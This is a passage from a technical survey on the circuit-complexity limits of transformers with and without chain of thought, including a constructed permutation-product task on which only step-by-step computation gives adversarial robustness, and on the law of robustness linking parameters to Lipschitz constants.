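An automaton remembers only its latest state, but a chain of thought keeps every token within reach of attention. Li and colleagues use this to simulate an arbitrary circuit, one gate per step. Their smallest illustration has two input bits and two gates. Gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 takes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. On the input 0, 1 the chain works like this:

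- The model fetches input 1, which is 0, negates it and writes 1.
- It fetches input 2 and the token it has just written, both of which are 1, and writes their AND, which is 1.

The circuit's wiring comes from the position embedding, the part of each token's vector that encodes its place in the text. At each position, the embedding lists the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two positions that feed it. An embedding size proportional to $\log n$ is enough to store these numbers, and constant precision is enough for the rest. A circuit with $T$ gates takes about $T$ steps, however deep it is. Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero, because a value that took all the layers to compute becomes an input to the first layer of the next run.

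A larger circuit requires more weights as well as more steps, because the construction gives each gate its own position embedding. The weights therefore encode the whole circuit, and the model needs new ones for each input length. This is why Li and colleagues' transformers with polynomially many steps compute P/poly rather than only P. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, even when no simple rule generates the circuits.

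Merrill and Sabharwal avoid that cost by simulating a Turing machine, the standard model of a sequential computer. The machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A transformer has no tape to overwrite, so each token of the chain records one change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To find out what is under the head now, the model

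1. adds up all earlier moves to get the head's current position;
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position;
3. reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Each machine step takes one token. The weights encode only the machine's rules, so a single transformer handles inputs of every length. This construction uses the assumptions of the automaton proof and also assumes that a token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself.

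There is a matching bound in the other direction. A transformer that runs $n + t$ times and looks at no more than $n + t$ earlier positions each time does roughly $(n+t)^2$ work, apart from logarithmic factors. A Turing machine can imitate it in that time. Merrill and Sabharwal combine the two simulations:

$$\text{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \text{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

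A problem is in $\text{CoT}(t)$ if some transformer solves it with $t$ serial steps, and in $\text{TIME}(t)$ if some Turing machine solves it in time proportional to $t$. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The square of a polynomial is a polynomial, so transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P.

Averaging hard attention is an idealization of the softmax attention in real models. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin showed in 2026 that softmax attention is as powerful when chains can be of unlimited length, since softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can then simulate any Turing machine. Feng and colleagues had already built softmax transformers for their two mathematical tasks, with five layers for arithmetic and four for linear equations. Each layer has five attention heads, and the embedding size does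 not depend on the length of the problem. The chains look like ordinary worked solutions, in which each line simplifies the one before.

### How long the chain has to be

Very short chains add little. If each token is 0 or 1, a chain of $T$ tokens can take only $2^T$ forms, and a circuit can try them all in parallel. For each one, it checks whether the transformer would have written every token, and it outputs the answer from the one that passes. When $T = c\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the input length and $c$ is a constant, there are only $n^c$ forms, so the circuit keeps its constant depth and polynomial size. For an input of a million tokens and a chain of 20 binary tokens, the circuit checks about a million candidates. Li and colleagues conclude that logarithmically many steps leave a log-precision transformer in TC0 and a constant-precision one in AC0, even with a polynomial embedding size.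 The TC0 result again assumes fixed-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal had a weaker bound of logarithmic memory for the same chain length, and they knew of no concrete problem on which such a short chain would help.

So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no chain of logarithmic length can solve the permutation product problem, while about $n$ steps are enough. A model can shorten the chain somewhat by storing a larger table. With 1,728,000 entries instead of 14,400, it could multiply the running product by two permutations at once and halve the number of steps. Each additional permutation per step multiplies the size of the table by 120.

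Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound implies minimum chain lengths for harder problems. If a Turing machine needs time $n^6$ to solve a problem, then a fixed-size transformer needs a chain of roughly $n^3$ steps, since a shorter chain would give a Turing machine that solves the problem faster. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar bound for memory: a problem that requires much more than logarithmic memory needs at least about as many steps as cells of memory. These arguments cover only problems that take every sequential computer a lot of time or memory. For hard-attention transformers, Kolaitis and Sengupta credit Bavandpour, Huang, Rofin and Hahn (2025) with working out lower bounds on chain length for a range of natural algorithmic problems.

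The main theorems differ as much in their assumptions as in their conclusions:

| Serial steps | What the transformer can compute | Attention | Precision | Embedding size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 | softmax or averaging hard | logarithmic | up to polynomial | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| proportional to $\log n$ | only problems in TC0 | softmax | logarithmic, fixed-point | up to polynomial | Li and colleagues |
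| $n+1$ | every regular language | averaging hard | logarithmic | fixed | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| proportional to $n$ | every regular language | softmax | constant | logarithmic | Li and colleagues |
| polynomial | exactly P | averaging hard | logarithmic | fixed | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial | exactly P/poly | softmax | constant | logarithmic | Li and colleagues |

With a number of chain-of-thought steps that grows linearly with input length, a transformer can solve any problem that takes a Turing machine linear time, but none that takes much more than quadratic time. With about $n^2$ steps, a transformer can use an ordinary graph search to decide whether one node of a directed graph is reachable from another. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that fewer steps would be enough.

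### Blank tokens, extra layers and loops

A chain of thought makes a transformer's computation deeper as well as its text longer, whereas blank padding tokens only lengthen the text. Suppose a model receives a thousand dots after the question, or has to write them before it may answer. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, but a position in layer 7 can use only results computed by layer 6, so no result passes through more rounds than there are layers. The dots also carry no results forward, since they are the same whatever the model has computed. Polynomially many dots make the equivalent circuit wider but not deeper, so the model stays in TC0. Li and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Jason Wei and others, in which a language model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly.

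Adding layers makes the circuit deeper. If the number of layers grows in proportion to $\log n$, the circuit has logarithmic depth and majority gates, so the model falls within the class TC1, which contains NC1. That many rounds of multiplying neighbours in pairs are enough to compute the permutation product. In the example above, the first round turns the four permutations into 13452 and 43215, and the second gives 54312. But each layer has its own weights, so longer inputs need a larger model.

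A looped transformer avoids this by running the same layers repeatedly, passing the full vectors from one round to the next without writing a token. Each round adds depth but no new weights. Li and colleagues' gate-by-gate method adapts to loops, although they do not prove a theorem about looped transformers. The adapted method gives every gate its own position, using blank tokens to make room. In each round, every position reads its gate's two inputs and recomputes the gate's value. After $d$ rounds, all gates at depth $d$ or less are correct. Logarithmically many rounds therefore cover NC1 and stay within TC1, and polynomially many cover all of P.

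| Addition to a fixed-depth transformer | Class it reaches | Do longer inputs need more layers of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| polynomially many blank tokens | still within TC0 | no |
| layers in proportion to $\log n$ | within TC1, enough for the permutation product | yes |
| loops in proportion to $\log n$, with blank tokens | NC1 and possibly more, within TC1 | no |
| polynomially many loops, with blank tokens | P | no |
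| polynomially many chain-of-thought steps | P | no |

The methods in the last two rows reach the same class but take different numbers of steps. The gate-by-gate chain takes one step per gate, so its length depends on the circuit's size, while the number of loops depends on the circuit's depth. To multiply a thousand permutations, a chain that writes each running product takes a thousand steps, while a loop needs ten rounds of multiplication. The loop loses this advantage if every gate has to wait for the one before. A task that requires serial computation therefore needs depth, which either a chain of thought or a loop can provide.

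### Trained transformers on serial tasks

Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers behave as the theorems predict. They trained models of various depths from scratch on four tasks:

- adding numbers modulo 2 or 7, which is in TC0;
- multiplying permutations of five objects;
- iterated squaring, in which the model squares a number modulo a prime again and again;
- the circuit value problem, the P-complete task of working out a given circuit's output.

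Cryptographers rely on the assumption that a form of iterated squaring has no parallel shortcut. Each model had an embedding size of 512 and eight attention heads. It trained for a million steps on batches of 64 newly generated examples, so memorizing earlier examples could not help.

The experiments compared three kinds of training. In the first, the model had to give the answer at once. In the second, it learned to write out the intermediate results before the answer. The third was a control, needed because worked solutions give a model more information than final answers do, and this alone might explain a difference. Models in the control group also had to predict the intermediate results, but could not read them back.

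On permutations, the models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the rate of random guessing when the model has to name each of the five entries of the product. Only the models with a chain solved the task well. With a chain, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. Models with a chain also beat the control group on all three serial tasks, by the widest margins when the models had few layers. On addition modulo 7, shallow models in the control group did well up to a moderate length, as expected for a task in TC0, though a chain still helped on long inputs.

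Li and colleagues scored chain of thought strictly. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got every token of the solution right, even though a model could make a mistake along the way and still reach the correct result.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when models did arithmetic, solved linear equations, found the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and computed the fewest edits that turn one string into another. The last two are textbook problems that build an answer from a table of smaller answers. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models that learned from worked solutions mastered all four tasks and also handled longer inputs than they had trained on.

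The control makes it unlikely that extra information explains the whole difference, but it can't isolate expressive power. After 20 permutations, a model in the control group has to compute the product of all 20 from the raw input. A model with a chain only has to do one multiplication, because it has already written out the previous product. That single multiplication is easier to learn and also requires less depth to compute.

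### Growing inputs, worst cases and conjectures

The TC0 upper bound applies as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. In a discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), one participant conceded that it is hard to match such statements to real systems, in which even a "shallow" network can have hundreds of layers. The mismatch is serious for NC1 problems such as multiplying a long list of permutations. Multiplying a million permutations in pairs takes only 20 rounds, so if each round takes a few layers, a 100-layer transformer has enough depth to do it without writing out intermediate steps, although it might need a great deal of width. The TC0 results don't rule this out, because they only guarantee failure at some length, which may be far beyond any real input. Depth becomes a practical limit sooner on problems like circuit evaluation, where a chain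 of a few hundred dependent gates exceeds the number of layers.

The theorems are also about worst cases, so they don't show whether the permutation product is hard on typical lists. Adversarial loss depends on how hard it is in those typical cases.

Most of the separations depend on unproved conjectures. If TC0 equaled NC1, the permutation product would no longer need a chain. If TC0 equaled P, a chain would not let models with a polynomial embedding size solve any more problems. Conditional results can lose their support suddenly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recalls the many lower bounds researchers had derived from the exponential time hypothesis before it was refuted in October, including an exponential bound for finding a large group of mutually connected nodes in a graph.

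Techniques for proving lower bounds are improving too. According to Aaronson, the new proofs of VP ≠ VNP end in diagonalization, a very old method that should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that an OpenAI model, on the way to a result about multiplying matrices, proved that checking a list for duplicates takes circuits whose size grows faster than linearly. This is the first such bound for a natural problem of this kind. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that no polynomial size is enough, but only for constant-depth circuits.

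Two gains from a chain can be proved without relying on a conjecture. With constant precision, a transformer without a chain is confined to AC0 and cannot compute parity, while one with a chain of linear length can. The second gain holds for logarithmic precision and follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, although they emphasize separations that depend on conjectures. A fixed-size transformer without a chain does only about $n^2$ work. By the time hierarchy theorem, Turing machines can solve some problems in time $n^3$ that they cannot solve in anything close to $n^2$. A transformer with a chain of about $n^3$ steps can solve these problems, but no fixed-size transformer without a chain can. This gain comes from the amount of work, not its serial order. A transformer whose embedding size grows with the input can do more work in one run, so the argument does not apply to it.

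The upper bound holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot take a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer beyond TC0 if it answers without intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the constructions that use a chain of thought do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

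## A task on which only step-by-step computation is robust

The permutation product problem seems to be hard for a transformer that answers at once but is easy for one that writes down running products. Degwekar and colleagues showed how to turn a hard function into a classification task that is easy to get right normally but hard under attack. Together, these results give a task on which a transformer with a chain of thought can be perfectly robust, while one without it can do no better under attack than always giving the same answer. No published paper appears to state this combined result. It is derived here from published theorems and a few steps they leave out.

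### The task

Draw $n$ permutations of five objects, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, independently and uniformly at random, and let $\pi$ be their product. The label $y$ is 1 if $\pi$ sends 1 to a smaller number than it sends 2, and 0 otherwise. In five-digit notation, this means checking whether the first digit of $\pi$ is smaller than the second. The input consists of the label, followed by three copies of each permutation:

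$$x = (\,y,\ \sigma_1, \sigma_1, \sigma_1,\ \sigma_2, \sigma_2, \sigma_2,\ \dots,\ \sigma_n, \sigma_n, \sigma_n\,).$$

The adversary may change any one of these $3n+1$ tokens into any other token.

For example, when $n = 4$, the list 21345, 23451, 32154, 51234 has product 54312. Since 5 is larger than 4, the label is 0, and the input is a 0 followed by twelve permutations. A classifier that outputs the first token is always right on clean inputs, but the adversary can always change that token, so the classifier's adversarial loss is 1, the worst possible.

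A robust classifier ignores the first token. It takes a majority vote within each triple, multiplies the winners and compares two digits. Suppose the adversary changes the middle copy of 32154 to 42153:

| Step | Copies it reads | Winner | Product it reads back | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21345, 21345, 21345 | 21345 | – | 21345 |
| 2 | 23451, 23451, 23451 | 23451 | 21345 | 13452 |
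| 3 | 32154, 42153, 32154 | 32154 | 13452 | 43125 |
| 4 | 51234, 51234, 51234 | 51234 | 43125 | 54312 |
| 5 | – | – | 54312 | 0 |

One change corrupts at most one of a permutation's three copies, so a majority vote still recovers the permutation and the adversarial loss is exactly 0. The repetition is essential because, with a single copy of each permutation, the same change would have produced 45312 and the label 1, and no classifier could have determined which list was the original.

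A transformer can carry out each step with a few layers. Suppose it represents a permutation as a vector with a 1 in one of 120 places and 0 elsewhere. Attention averages the three copies, which puts at least ⅔ in the right place and at most ⅓ in any other, so a threshold at ½ recovers the original vector. The same kind of rounding repaired Nakkiran's Construction 1. The rest of the step is one lookup in the multiplication table.

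The published theorems also cover this classifier directly, because a finite automaton can compute it. Reading from left to right, the automaton has to store the running product and at most two tokens of an unfinished triple, which takes about 1.8 million states. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on regular languages then gives a transformer that needs one step per input token and one more for the answer. Li and colleagues' theorem gives a transformer with softmax attention and constant precision, and neither theorem relies on a conjecture.

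Writing $2t+1$ copies of each permutation protects the input against any $t$ changes. Protecting a long input against changes to a constant fraction of it requires a stronger error-correcting code than repetition, and Degwekar and colleagues point to codes that tolerate errors in nearly a quarter of the symbols. The chain of thought then has to decode the message first, which adds polynomially many steps.

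### Why answering at once fails

As in the proof by Degwekar and colleagues, an adversary who always overwrites the first token with 0 turns any robust classifier into a predictor for the hard function. Here the predictor writes each permutation of a random list three times, puts a 0 in front and runs the classifier. It names the right label with a probability of at least 1 minus the classifier's adversarial loss. Copying tokens takes no computation, so if the classifier is a transformer without a chain, the predictor is a TC0 circuit. Suppose that no TC0 circuit predicts the label of a random list with a probability above $\tfrac12 + n^{-k}$, for any constant $k$. Then the possible classifiers compare as follows:

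| Classifier | Standard loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| outputs the first token | 0 | 1 |
| always answers 0 | ½ | ½ |
| any transformer without a chain | can be 0 | at least $\tfrac12 - n^{-k}$ |
| transformer that writes the running products | 0 | 0 |

The argument depends on the assumption about random lists. Barrington's worst-case theorem does not settle it, because the lists that a TC0 circuit gets wrong could be extremely rare.

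### Typical lists are as hard as the hardest ones

Permutation products have an unusual property that rules this out. Any list can be disguised as a random one without changing its product. Choose random permutations $r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}$ and insert each, followed by its inverse, between two neighbours:

$$\sigma_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1}\sigma_2 r_2,\quad r_2^{-1}\sigma_3 r_3,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1}\sigma_n.$$

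When we multiply the new list, each $r_i$ cancels with its inverse. For the example above, let $r_1$ = 32145, $r_2$ = 42315 and $r_3$ = 12435. Each swaps two objects, so it is its own inverse. The list becomes 31245, 51423, 32541, 51243, which has no visible relation to the original, but its product is still 54312. With random choices of $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, each of the 1,728,000 four-item lists with this product is equally likely. Multiplying the first item by a known permutation $u$ on the left and the last by a known permutation $w$ on the right changes the product from $\pi$ to $u\pi w$.

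This property, called random self-reducibility, turns a circuit that is slightly better than chance on random lists into one that is right on every list. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, give such an argument for circuits that name the whole product. It needs a small change for a yes-or-no label. Suppose a TC0 circuit $C$ predicts the label of a random list with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is at least $n^{-k}$. Let $p(\alpha)$ be the probability that $C$ outputs 1 on a random list whose product is $\alpha$. These are only 120 numbers, and a circuit can store them. To find the unknown product $\pi$ of a given list:

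1. For each of the 14,400 pairs $(u, w)$, make many disguised lists with product $u\pi w$ and run $C$ on all of them at once. The share of 1s estimates $p(u\pi w)$.
2. For each of the 120 candidates $\rho$, compare the estimates with the stored values of $p(u\rho w)$.
3. Output the candidate that fits for every pair.

The true product fits. To see why no other candidate does, we need two facts about the label and one about permutations.

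Swapping the first two digits of a permutation, and also the next two, flips the label, as when 54312 becomes 45132. The two swaps together preserve parity. The 120 permutations therefore form 60 pairs, and the two permutations in each pair have the same parity and opposite labels. If $C$ has an advantage of $\delta$, then $p$ differs within these pairs by $2\delta$ on average, and so by at least $2\delta$ in some pair.

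Suppose a wrong candidate $\rho$ fitted everywhere, so that $p(u\rho w)$ was within $\delta/60$ of $p(u\pi w)$ for every $u$ and $w$. Let $k = \pi^{-1}\rho$, so that $\rho = \pi k$. Then multiplying by $k$, or by any copy of $k$ with the five objects renamed, would change $p$ by less than $\delta/60$. Every even permutation of five objects is a product of fewer than 120 such copies, so fewer than 120 of these changes would connect the two members of any pair, and $p$ would differ by less than $2\delta$ in every pair. This contradicts the previous paragraph, so only the true product fits everywhere.

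Estimates accurate to about $\delta/250$ are enough to tell the candidates apart. Getting them takes a number of runs proportional to $n/\delta^2$, which is polynomial in $n$. The circuit does the runs in parallel, counts the results with majority gates, and makes a final comparison of fixed size, so its depth stays constant. With that many runs, the chance of an error on any particular list is below $120^{-n}$. There are $120^n$ lists, so some choice of the random permutations works for all of them, and the circuit's designer can build in that choice. The resulting TC0 circuit solves every instance of an NC1-complete problem.

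The choice of label matters here. A TC0 circuit can always find the parity of the product by counting the odd permutations in the list. This doubles the best success rate for naming the whole product, from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60, as He and colleagues show. Any label correlated with parity would give a shallow classifier a similar advantage. The more familiar question of whether the product leaves all objects in place is also unsuitable, because the answer "no" is right 119 times out of 120.

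Miles and Viola (2014) had already proved a closely related theorem in *Shielding circuits with groups*. They hid each secret in a product of even permutations to protect cryptographic hardware from attackers who can observe some simple function of its wires. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for every $k$ and infinitely many lengths $t$, fixing the product of the list that a small TC0 circuit reads shifts the distribution of the circuit's output by at most $t^{-k}$. At those lengths, the circuit can't predict a label that equals 1 for half of the possible products much better than chance. If the task draws only from the 60 even permutations, their theorem can therefore replace the argument above.

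### Which assumptions the result needs

The circuit in this argument has the stored table and the lucky random choices built in separately for each length, with no rule for finding them. The argument therefore needs a slightly stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1, namely that NC1 is not contained in non-uniform TC0, where circuits need not be generated by a simple rule. He and colleagues also point out that the usual form of the conjecture implies only that every circuit family fails at infinitely many lengths. The lower bound on adversarial loss then holds at infinitely many $n$. Extending it to all sufficiently large $n$ requires assuming that the failures occur at all sufficiently large lengths, which seems just as plausible.

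According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a TC0 circuit can approximate any softmax transformer of bounded depth with an error smaller than $2^{-q(n)}$, for any polynomial $q$. More precise arithmetic could therefore make a transformer robust without chain of thought only if its scores for the two labels were almost exactly equal.

For transformers with constant precision, the result needs no conjecture. The task uses random bits instead of permutations, with each bit written three times, and the label is their parity. He and colleagues cite a theorem of Johan Håstad by which AC0 circuits of polynomial size predict the parity of $n$ random bits with a probability that exceeds ½ by at most an almost exponentially small amount. Constant-precision transformers without a chain are AC0 circuits, so their adversarial loss on this task is almost ½ or more. With a chain of linear length, they can take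 a majority vote over the copies of each bit, update the parity bit by bit and reach zero loss. This proves that a chain can supply robustness, though for a weak kind of transformer. With logarithmic precision, a model can count the 1s without a chain, so the gap disappears.

A different variant of the task would remain hard for TC0 circuits even if TC0 equaled NC1. It uses lists of $t$ permutations of $t$ objects, which Eric Miles considered in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (2013). If a logarithmic-depth circuit gained a noticeable advantage on random lists of this kind, then logarithmic-depth circuits could solve every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, which theorists consider unlikely. The label "1 goes to a smaller number than 2" is still balanced among even permutations. A chain only has to follow objects 1 and 2 through the list, which takes about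 $2t$ steps.

The chain can skip some products, but it can't be very short. With a chain of logarithmic length, a fixed-point transformer stays inside TC0, so its adversarial loss would stay near ½. Filler of any length doesn't help either. He et al. prove that if a shallow procedure replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the model's accuracy falls to what a shallow circuit could achieve. On this task, a robust classifier would therefore lose its robustness if someone replaced its chain with dots. Running the same layers in a loop a logarithmic number of times would also work.

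### How long the list has to be

None of this says at what length a particular transformer starts to fail. He and colleagues trained small transformers on products of even permutations, without an adversary or a leading label. Even when training supplied the right running product at every position, models without a chain lost track after a certain number of permutations, and this number depended on depth:

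| Layers | Permutations tracked without a chain |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Each doubling of the depth multiplied the number of permutations the model could track by almost four. If this pattern continued, a model with 100 layers would track about 12,000 permutations, though three data points can hardly establish that it does. For large models, then, expressive power might become the obstacle only when the list is very long.

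Models trained to write the running products gave correct answers at every length tested, up to 128. When the experimenters replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). These results fit the theory well, but a further test fits it less well. Some models were trained to write only every second product, or even fewer, so each step had to multiply several permutations. A single pass can easily multiply two permutations, yet all of these models stayed at the level of guessing because training failed to find a computation that the network could express.

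The same paper gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model correctly named the product of four permutations 62% of the time when it could reason first. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3%. The TC0 limit does not explain these failures, because four permutations is a very short list and the models did just as badly without a chain on products that a shallow circuit can compute, such as sums modulo 60.

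If such an experiment added the leading label, a model trained on clean inputs could reach zero loss by copying the first token, so training would not require it to learn anything about permutations, with or without a chain. Experimenters would have to train it on attacked inputs or show it worked solutions. That would test whether training can find the robust classifier that the theorem guarantees exists, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

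### Looking for a natural task

The leading token is the least natural part of the construction, because hard problems don't normally come with the answer written at the front. Nakkiran compares relying on such a feature to cheating, since a robust classifier has to "actually solve the problem". A natural task that requires depth only under attack would be a more convincing example.

Depth can matter on typical inputs in a model that statisticians study for its own sake, the broadcast model used in reconstructing evolutionary trees. The root of a tree receives a random label, and every node passes its label to its $k$ children. Each child copies the label with probability $\theta$ and otherwise receives a random one. The task is to infer the root's label from the leaves. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2019) constructs a version with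 16 labels in which the leaves determine the root with probability at least 0.999, but doing any better than guessing is NC1-hard on average. The proof uses the same trick of inserting random group elements that cancel.

However, that version has no easier way to compute the answer, so an accurate classifier needs as much depth as a robust one. It also lies below a threshold, the Kesten–Stigum bound $k\theta^2 = 1$ in the simplest case, under which enough random noise on the leaves destroys all information about the root. No classifier can then recover the root if an adversary can alter that many leaves.

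The two-label version looks more promising. When $k\theta^2$ is large enough, Moitra and colleagues prove that a TC0 circuit can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy on typical leaves. They also prove that, for some values of $k$ and $\theta$, computing the exact probability of each root label from arbitrary leaves is NC1-complete. An adversary who changes a few leaves of a typical tree produces an input between typical and arbitrary, which neither theorem covers. If such inputs required depth, this would be a natural example. But they may well not require it, because the TC0 circuit takes majority votes within parts of the tree, and majority votes withstand a few changes.

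### What no chain of polynomial length can supply

Li and colleagues proved that transformers with polynomially many chain-of-thought steps compute only what polynomial-size circuits can compute. If robust classification requires circuits of superpolynomial size, no chain of polynomial length can achieve it.

Degwekar and colleagues give a task with no planted label that probably requires more. It uses a random linear code, which turns $n$ bits into $m = 8n$ bits by taking parities of randomly chosen subsets. Inputs of the first class are random codewords, and inputs of the second class are codewords with every bit flipped. The task is easy on clean inputs because codewords satisfy a known set of parity checks. If the adversary flips a tenth of the bits, the two classes remain far enough apart for a classifier with unlimited time to distinguish them, but an efficient one would have to decode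 a random linear code, a problem on which cryptographers base encryption schemes.

A network's weights might contain information about the code that is useful for decoding but took a very long time to compute. The argument therefore assumes that decoding stays hard even given a polynomial amount of advice from unlimited precomputation on the code. Under that assumption, no chain of polynomial length is robust, even if the adversary flips bits at random.

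The task seems much easier when the adversary can flip only about $0.1\sqrt{m}$ bits, which for $m = 10{,}000$ is 10 flips instead of 1,000. Degwekar and colleagues show how to generate a random-looking code together with a secret set of parity checks, each involving only about $\sqrt{m}$ bits. A few flips spoil only a minority of these checks, so the others still reveal the class. A TC0 circuit can compute many parities and count the results, so a chain seems unnecessary at this noise level. As the adversary grows stronger, the task may go from easy enough for a single pass to too hard for any polynomial chain, with only a narrow range in between where steps would help.

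A short program can decode a random linear code. The weights can store the code in $8n^2$ bits, and a chain of exponential length can try all $2^n$ codewords in turn. Nakkiran originally used a random function of $n$ bits as the hard function, and a typical one has no short program. Weights of $B$ bits can define at most $2^B$ different classifiers, however long their chains are, but there are $2^{2^n}$ possible functions. For $n = 100$, a model needs weights of about $4 \times 10^{26}$ bits to predict a typical random function correctly on just 51% of inputs. A chain of thought can only rearrange information already in the weights and the input, so extra steps cannot make up for too few parameters on this task.

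## The view that robustness needs parameters, not steps

No chain of thought can make up for too few parameters on a random function, and the best-known theorem on what robustness requires suggests that this problem is much more general.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant of a network's output, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Suppose a network outputs 1 for spam and −1 for other email, and the sign of the output is the label. If the Lipschitz constant is $L$, an adversary has to move an input by at least $1/L$ to bring an output of 1 down to 0. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness, but a network with a large one can still be robust, because its output may change steeply only in places that few inputs come near.

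The law concerns networks that fit noisy labels. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. Take $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs and a network with $p$ parameters. If the network's mean squared error on the training set is at least $\varepsilon$ below $\sigma^2$, then with high probability

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

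where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels in any way at all takes roughly $n$ parameters, and at that size the bound is of order $\sqrt d$. To keep the Lipschitz constant bounded as $d$ grows, a network needs about $nd$ parameters, which is $d$ times as many.

That number is also enough. Bubeck and Sellke put a smooth bump at each training point, with the label as its height, and add up the bumps. Each bump takes $d$ numbers for its position and one for its height, so the whole function has $n(d+1)$ parameters.

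### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The proof uses a property called isoperimetry, which Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere both have. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function of many variables is almost always close to its average:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

where $c$ depends on the distribution. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, a function with $L = 1$ strays from its average by 1 or more with a probability below $10^{-216}$. With $L = 10$, the bound is a much less restrictive 1.3%.

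Now let the labels be fair coin flips, 1 or −1. No function has an average close to both values, so one of the two is rare among its outputs, with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ if we ignore constants. About half of the examples carry that label, and the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Among $N$ candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is then at most

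$$N e^{-nd/L^2} = \exp\!\Big(\ln N - \frac{nd}{L^2}\Big),$$

which is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\ln N}$.

A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions. Bubeck and Sellke therefore round the weights to a grid fine enough that the outputs hardly change. This leaves a finite number of functions $N$, with $\ln N$ roughly proportional to the number of parameters $p$. The rounding step needs a limit on the size of the weights. Without one, the law can fail, as they show with a three-layer network that has a single adjustable weight. That weight ranges up to $2^{2^d}$, so it takes about $2^d$ bits to write down. The proof really limits information, and the number of parameters is only a convenient proxy for it.

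### Figures for real data

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so if its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between about 1 and 10 million. This is closer to the observed range than 60,000, which would be one parameter per image.

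For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate that good robust models need between $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had between $10^8$ and $10^9$. They call the comparison highly speculative, and its weakest part is the dimension. The ImageNet figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would make $nd$ about $6 \times 10^8$, within the range of those networks. The comparison also treats robust accuracy on new images as a sign of a small Lipschitz constant and a good fit to the training set, and it substitutes one measure of distance for another.

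### Extensions of the law

In a later paper, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the isoperimetry assumption and allow any distribution on a bounded region. This removes the factor $d$ from the bound, so about $n$ parameters may be enough. They point out that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. That is about 20 parameters per image, which is consistent with their law, and also with the original law if the effective dimension is about 20.

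They also prove a bound that holds for networks of any size. When $n$ is very large compared with $d$, the inputs lie close together, so a function that fits noisy labels must change steeply between neighbouring inputs.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) studies the two-layer networks for which theorists first conjectured the law. For piecewise-linear activation functions, the bound holds up to a logarithmic factor even if the weights are unlimited. The proof counts the places where the network's function bends, and enormous weights that cancel can't keep a smooth function's bends out of this count.

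*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026), the newest extension, covers distributions in which large deviations are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original rate still holds as long as the number of parameters is not much larger than $n$. Beyond that point the bound weakens, and for some distributions a bounded Lipschitz constant really does require fewer parameters, about $n\sqrt d$ instead of $nd$.

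| Source | Inputs | Networks | Order of the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | isoperimetric | $p$ bounded weights | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | any bounded distribution | $p$ bounded weights | $\sqrt{n/p}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | any bounded distribution | any | $n^{1/d}$ |
| Shmalo | Gaussian or uniform on a sphere | two layers, $m$ neurons, any weights | $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
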